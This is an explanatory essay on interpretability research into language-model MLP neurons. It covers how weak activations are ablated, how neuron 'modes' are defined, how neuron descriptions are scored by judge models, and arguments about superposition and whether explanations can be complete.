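A neuron for the *Titanic* seems simpler when we ignore its weak activations, but ignoring them is justified only if the model works nearly as well without them. Tigges and colleagues tested this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On every forward pass, they ablated the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the expert MLPs, and the model's loss rose by 2.9%. If the original loss were 2 nats per token, it would rise to about 2.06, and the model would typically assign about 6% less probability to the correct next token.

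Most of a neuron's influence came from positive activations above the 97th percentile and negative activations below the 3rd. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that descriptions of neurons became less accurate when the excerpts came from the full range of activations. This is somewhat less worrying because the activations that are hardest to describe also appear to affect the model least.

Average loss over ordinary text can hide larger damage to rarer abilities. If 1% of tokens require careful reasoning and the loss on those tokens doubles from 2 to 4 nats, the average rises by only 0.02 nats. Reasoning does seem to have been more fragile than the average suggests, because Tigges and colleagues describe restoring it by bringing back one kind of activation.

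To find out what the strong activations do, they traced which earlier neurons had driven each one and which later neurons used its output. They called this set of connections a subcircuit, and clustered each neuron's subcircuits into "modes". Two texts belong to the same mode if the same earlier neurons drive the neuron and the same later neurons use its output in both, regardless of how similar the texts seem to a reader.

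The definition improves on sorting texts by topic because it refers to the neuron's place in the computation. By this measure, most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. The rest had a small number of important modes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are truly polysemantic, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. They also include random directions as baselines. This control is necessary because if the clustering procedure also found tidy modes in random directions, we would learn little about neurons from it.

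Modes bring this work closer to causal variables than the audits do, but they also show how the two can differ. Suppose the Colorado neuron has an activation a of 1 in either mode, and another neuron has an activation c of 1 when a text is about the weather. Two later neurons could tell the modes apart:

tornado: ReLU(a + c − 1)
Colorado: ReLU(a − c)

On a text about Colorado that doesn't mention weather, the quantity that stands for Colorado, a − c, is 1 and the one that stands for tornadoes is 0. On a text about a tornado, the values are reversed. The first neuron, a, can be fully described, including both of its modes, but representing Colorado here takes two neurons. Raising a alone would promote Colorado in one context and tornadoes in another. A researcher can predict this from the two modes, but not from the neuron's main description alone.

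### How well the descriptions predict

Tigges and colleagues used AI agents to run experiments on each neuron and write a description of it. They then gave the description to a judge model and tested it in three ways.

In a detection test, the judge predicted from a neuron's description whether it would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This shows that the descriptions carry real information, but the task is easier than finding a neuron's firings in ordinary text. Suppose a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge has the same 5% error rate whether or not it fires. Among 10,000 passages, the judge would correctly flag 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only 16% of the flagged passages would contain a real firing. Random text is also an easy comparison, because a description of a Colorado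 neuron could pass without establishing whether the neuron fires on Utah.

The simulation test is more demanding, because it measures whether the predicted values can do the neuron's work. The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token in passages where it fired strongly. The score compares the damage from ablating the neuron with the damage that remains when the simulation stands in for it:

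recovered share = (damage repaired by the simulation) / (most damage that could be repaired)

The descriptions recovered 73% of the loss increase that the best possible repair could reverse. For example, if ablation raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible repair reversed 0.008 of that, a typical simulation would reverse about 0.006. So the descriptions capture most of what matters about strong firings.

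In the remaining test, the judge used descriptions to write new text, and this text made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that a description identifies the feature a neuron responds to most, but it doesn't show what else the neuron responds to, because text containing that feature can lack all the rarer features that also activate the neuron.

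All of these figures depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that interpretability is supposed to help anticipate unusual and unwanted behaviour, so success on familiar text is of limited value. The post asks for tests on gibberish, tokens known to make models malfunction, system prompts, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model can only learn from its prompt. It also proposes a useful minimum standard, that an explanation should predict a model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

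Bolukbasi and colleagues' results on BERT support this criticism. But the criticism is not a reason to prefer latents, since dictionaries trained on ordinary text are likely to do worst on the same unusual inputs.

### Ranges and components within a neuron

Some researchers accept that neurons mix meanings but try to separate those meanings within each neuron instead of using a dictionary. They propose that a neuron's activation may fall in one range for one concept and in a different range for another.

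Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) measure this separation with a score based on the Jensen–Shannon distance. Let P be the distribution of a neuron's activations on texts about one concept, Q the distribution on texts about another, and M the average of the two. The distance is

√(½·KL(P‖M) + ½·KL(Q‖M))

With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. Suppose a neuron's activations are as follows.

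| Activation | Texts about concept A | Texts about concept B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 0% | 40% |
| Middle | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| High | 0% | 80% | 40% |

Each KL term is 0.8·log₂(2) + 0.2·log₂(1) = 0.8, so the distance is √0.8 ≈ 0.89. The neuron responds to both concepts, but the strength of its response nearly always shows which one is present. Setting it to zero only when its activation is low would affect 80% of the texts about A and none of those about B, while ablating the whole neuron would affect every text about either concept.

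In such a case, calling the neuron "polysemantic" is accurate but misleading about how much information it carries. But the model may not separate the ranges that a researcher can. The neuron adds the same vector in every range, scaled by its activation. A single later ReLU neuron can respond only to activations above a threshold, or only to those below one. Picking out a band in between, such as activations that are low but not zero, requires another neuron. Fereidouni and colleagues developed their score to compare language models with sparse autoencoders. For both, it measures how well a unit's values sort concepts, not how later layers use those values.

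It is also possible to divide a neuron by its weights, without running the model at all. If one multiplies a weight vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, every token in the vocabulary receives a score z. The kurtosis of these scores measures how far a few of them stand out:

kurtosis = average of (z − z̄)⁴ / (variance of z)²

In 2026, researchers took high kurtosis as a sign that a direction has a single meaning. The kurtosis is about 998 if a vector promotes one token in 1,000 and leaves the rest unchanged, but only about 8 if it promotes 100 of the 1,000 equally. Their method learns several rotations of a neuron's weight vector, each of which turns it towards a direction with higher kurtosis, while a penalty discourages it from turning too far. Some such penalty is essential, because without it researchers could rotate any vector onto any other of the same length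 and find whatever meaning they liked.

If a neuron's vector does divide into readable parts, its meaning is composite. This need not contradict the 1% figure of Shone and Dunlap, because the parts may be related to each other. It also doesn't follow that the parts are better units for ablation. Suppose that

w = 0.8·(direction for "Paris") + 0.6·(direction for "pastry")

When the activation is 2, the neuron adds 1.6 of one direction and 1.2 of the other. The same activation sets both amounts, so no input can make the neuron add one direction without the other. Later layers may read only one of them, and other neurons may cancel the pastry direction. The components describe the neuron's contribution in finer detail, but the activation is still the smallest quantity that the model can vary.

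### From one meaning to a causal variable

*I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) offers theoretical support for the new results. Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not among MLP neurons, at least in well-trained models that use nearly all their capacity. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference, and the burden of correcting the resulting errors would probably outweigh the benefits. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, 458,752 neurons write to a stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. If most of those neurons contribute something distinct, their vectors must overlap.

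This would explain how neurons could be fairly clean while coordinates of the residual stream are not, as the symmetry test and the circuit experiments of Arora and colleagues also suggest. Dictionaries would still have a role in the residual stream but would be less necessary in the MLPs.

Linsefors also cites a recent parameter decomposition result in which a model's MLPs had fewer active components than neurons. If that count is right, the model has enough neurons to give each component its own. But superposition is only one cause of mixed neurons, and a network can mix quantities even when it has enough neurons to separate them. The ReLU example has two neurons and two components, and neither neuron lines up with either component.

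To show that a neuron is a causal variable, researchers have to intervene on it and compare the result with a prediction made beforehand. The "say a capital" neuron that Arora and colleagues found in Llama passed such a test, but their "state" neurons failed one despite equally sensible descriptions. The simulation scores of Tigges and colleagues come close to such a test for many more neurons, since they depend on the model's loss. But the simulation replaces a neuron's activation with a prediction of that same activation, so it shows only that the description can reproduce normal behaviour. It doesn't show what happens when the neuron takes a value from another input, which is where the ReLU example goes wrong.

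The Hindustan Times reports that Nanda worries researchers may make sense of some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. This objection applies even to neurons that pass. Cammarata could not explain 2–4% of poles. At the same rate, a model with as many neurons as Llama 3.1 8B, and so about 917,000 poles, would have between 18,000 and 37,000 unexplained poles. That count leaves out the rare modes of the other poles, and combinations of neurons whose joint effect differs from what each does alone.

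Cammarata replies that understanding compounds. Once researchers know what a neuron's neighbours do, few explanations of the neuron itself remain possible, much as the filled squares of a crossword limit the words that can cross them. Larger models also help, because their neurons tend to be narrower and so easier to recognise. This is a plausible account of how researchers would find errors in their explanations, and it gives native units a real advantage over latents, whose neighbours change whenever someone trains a new dictionary. But it works only for connections that are active on texts someone has examined. If a neuron's second mode appears once in 100 billion tokens, the explanations of the neuron and its neighbours can be fully consistent without including that mode.
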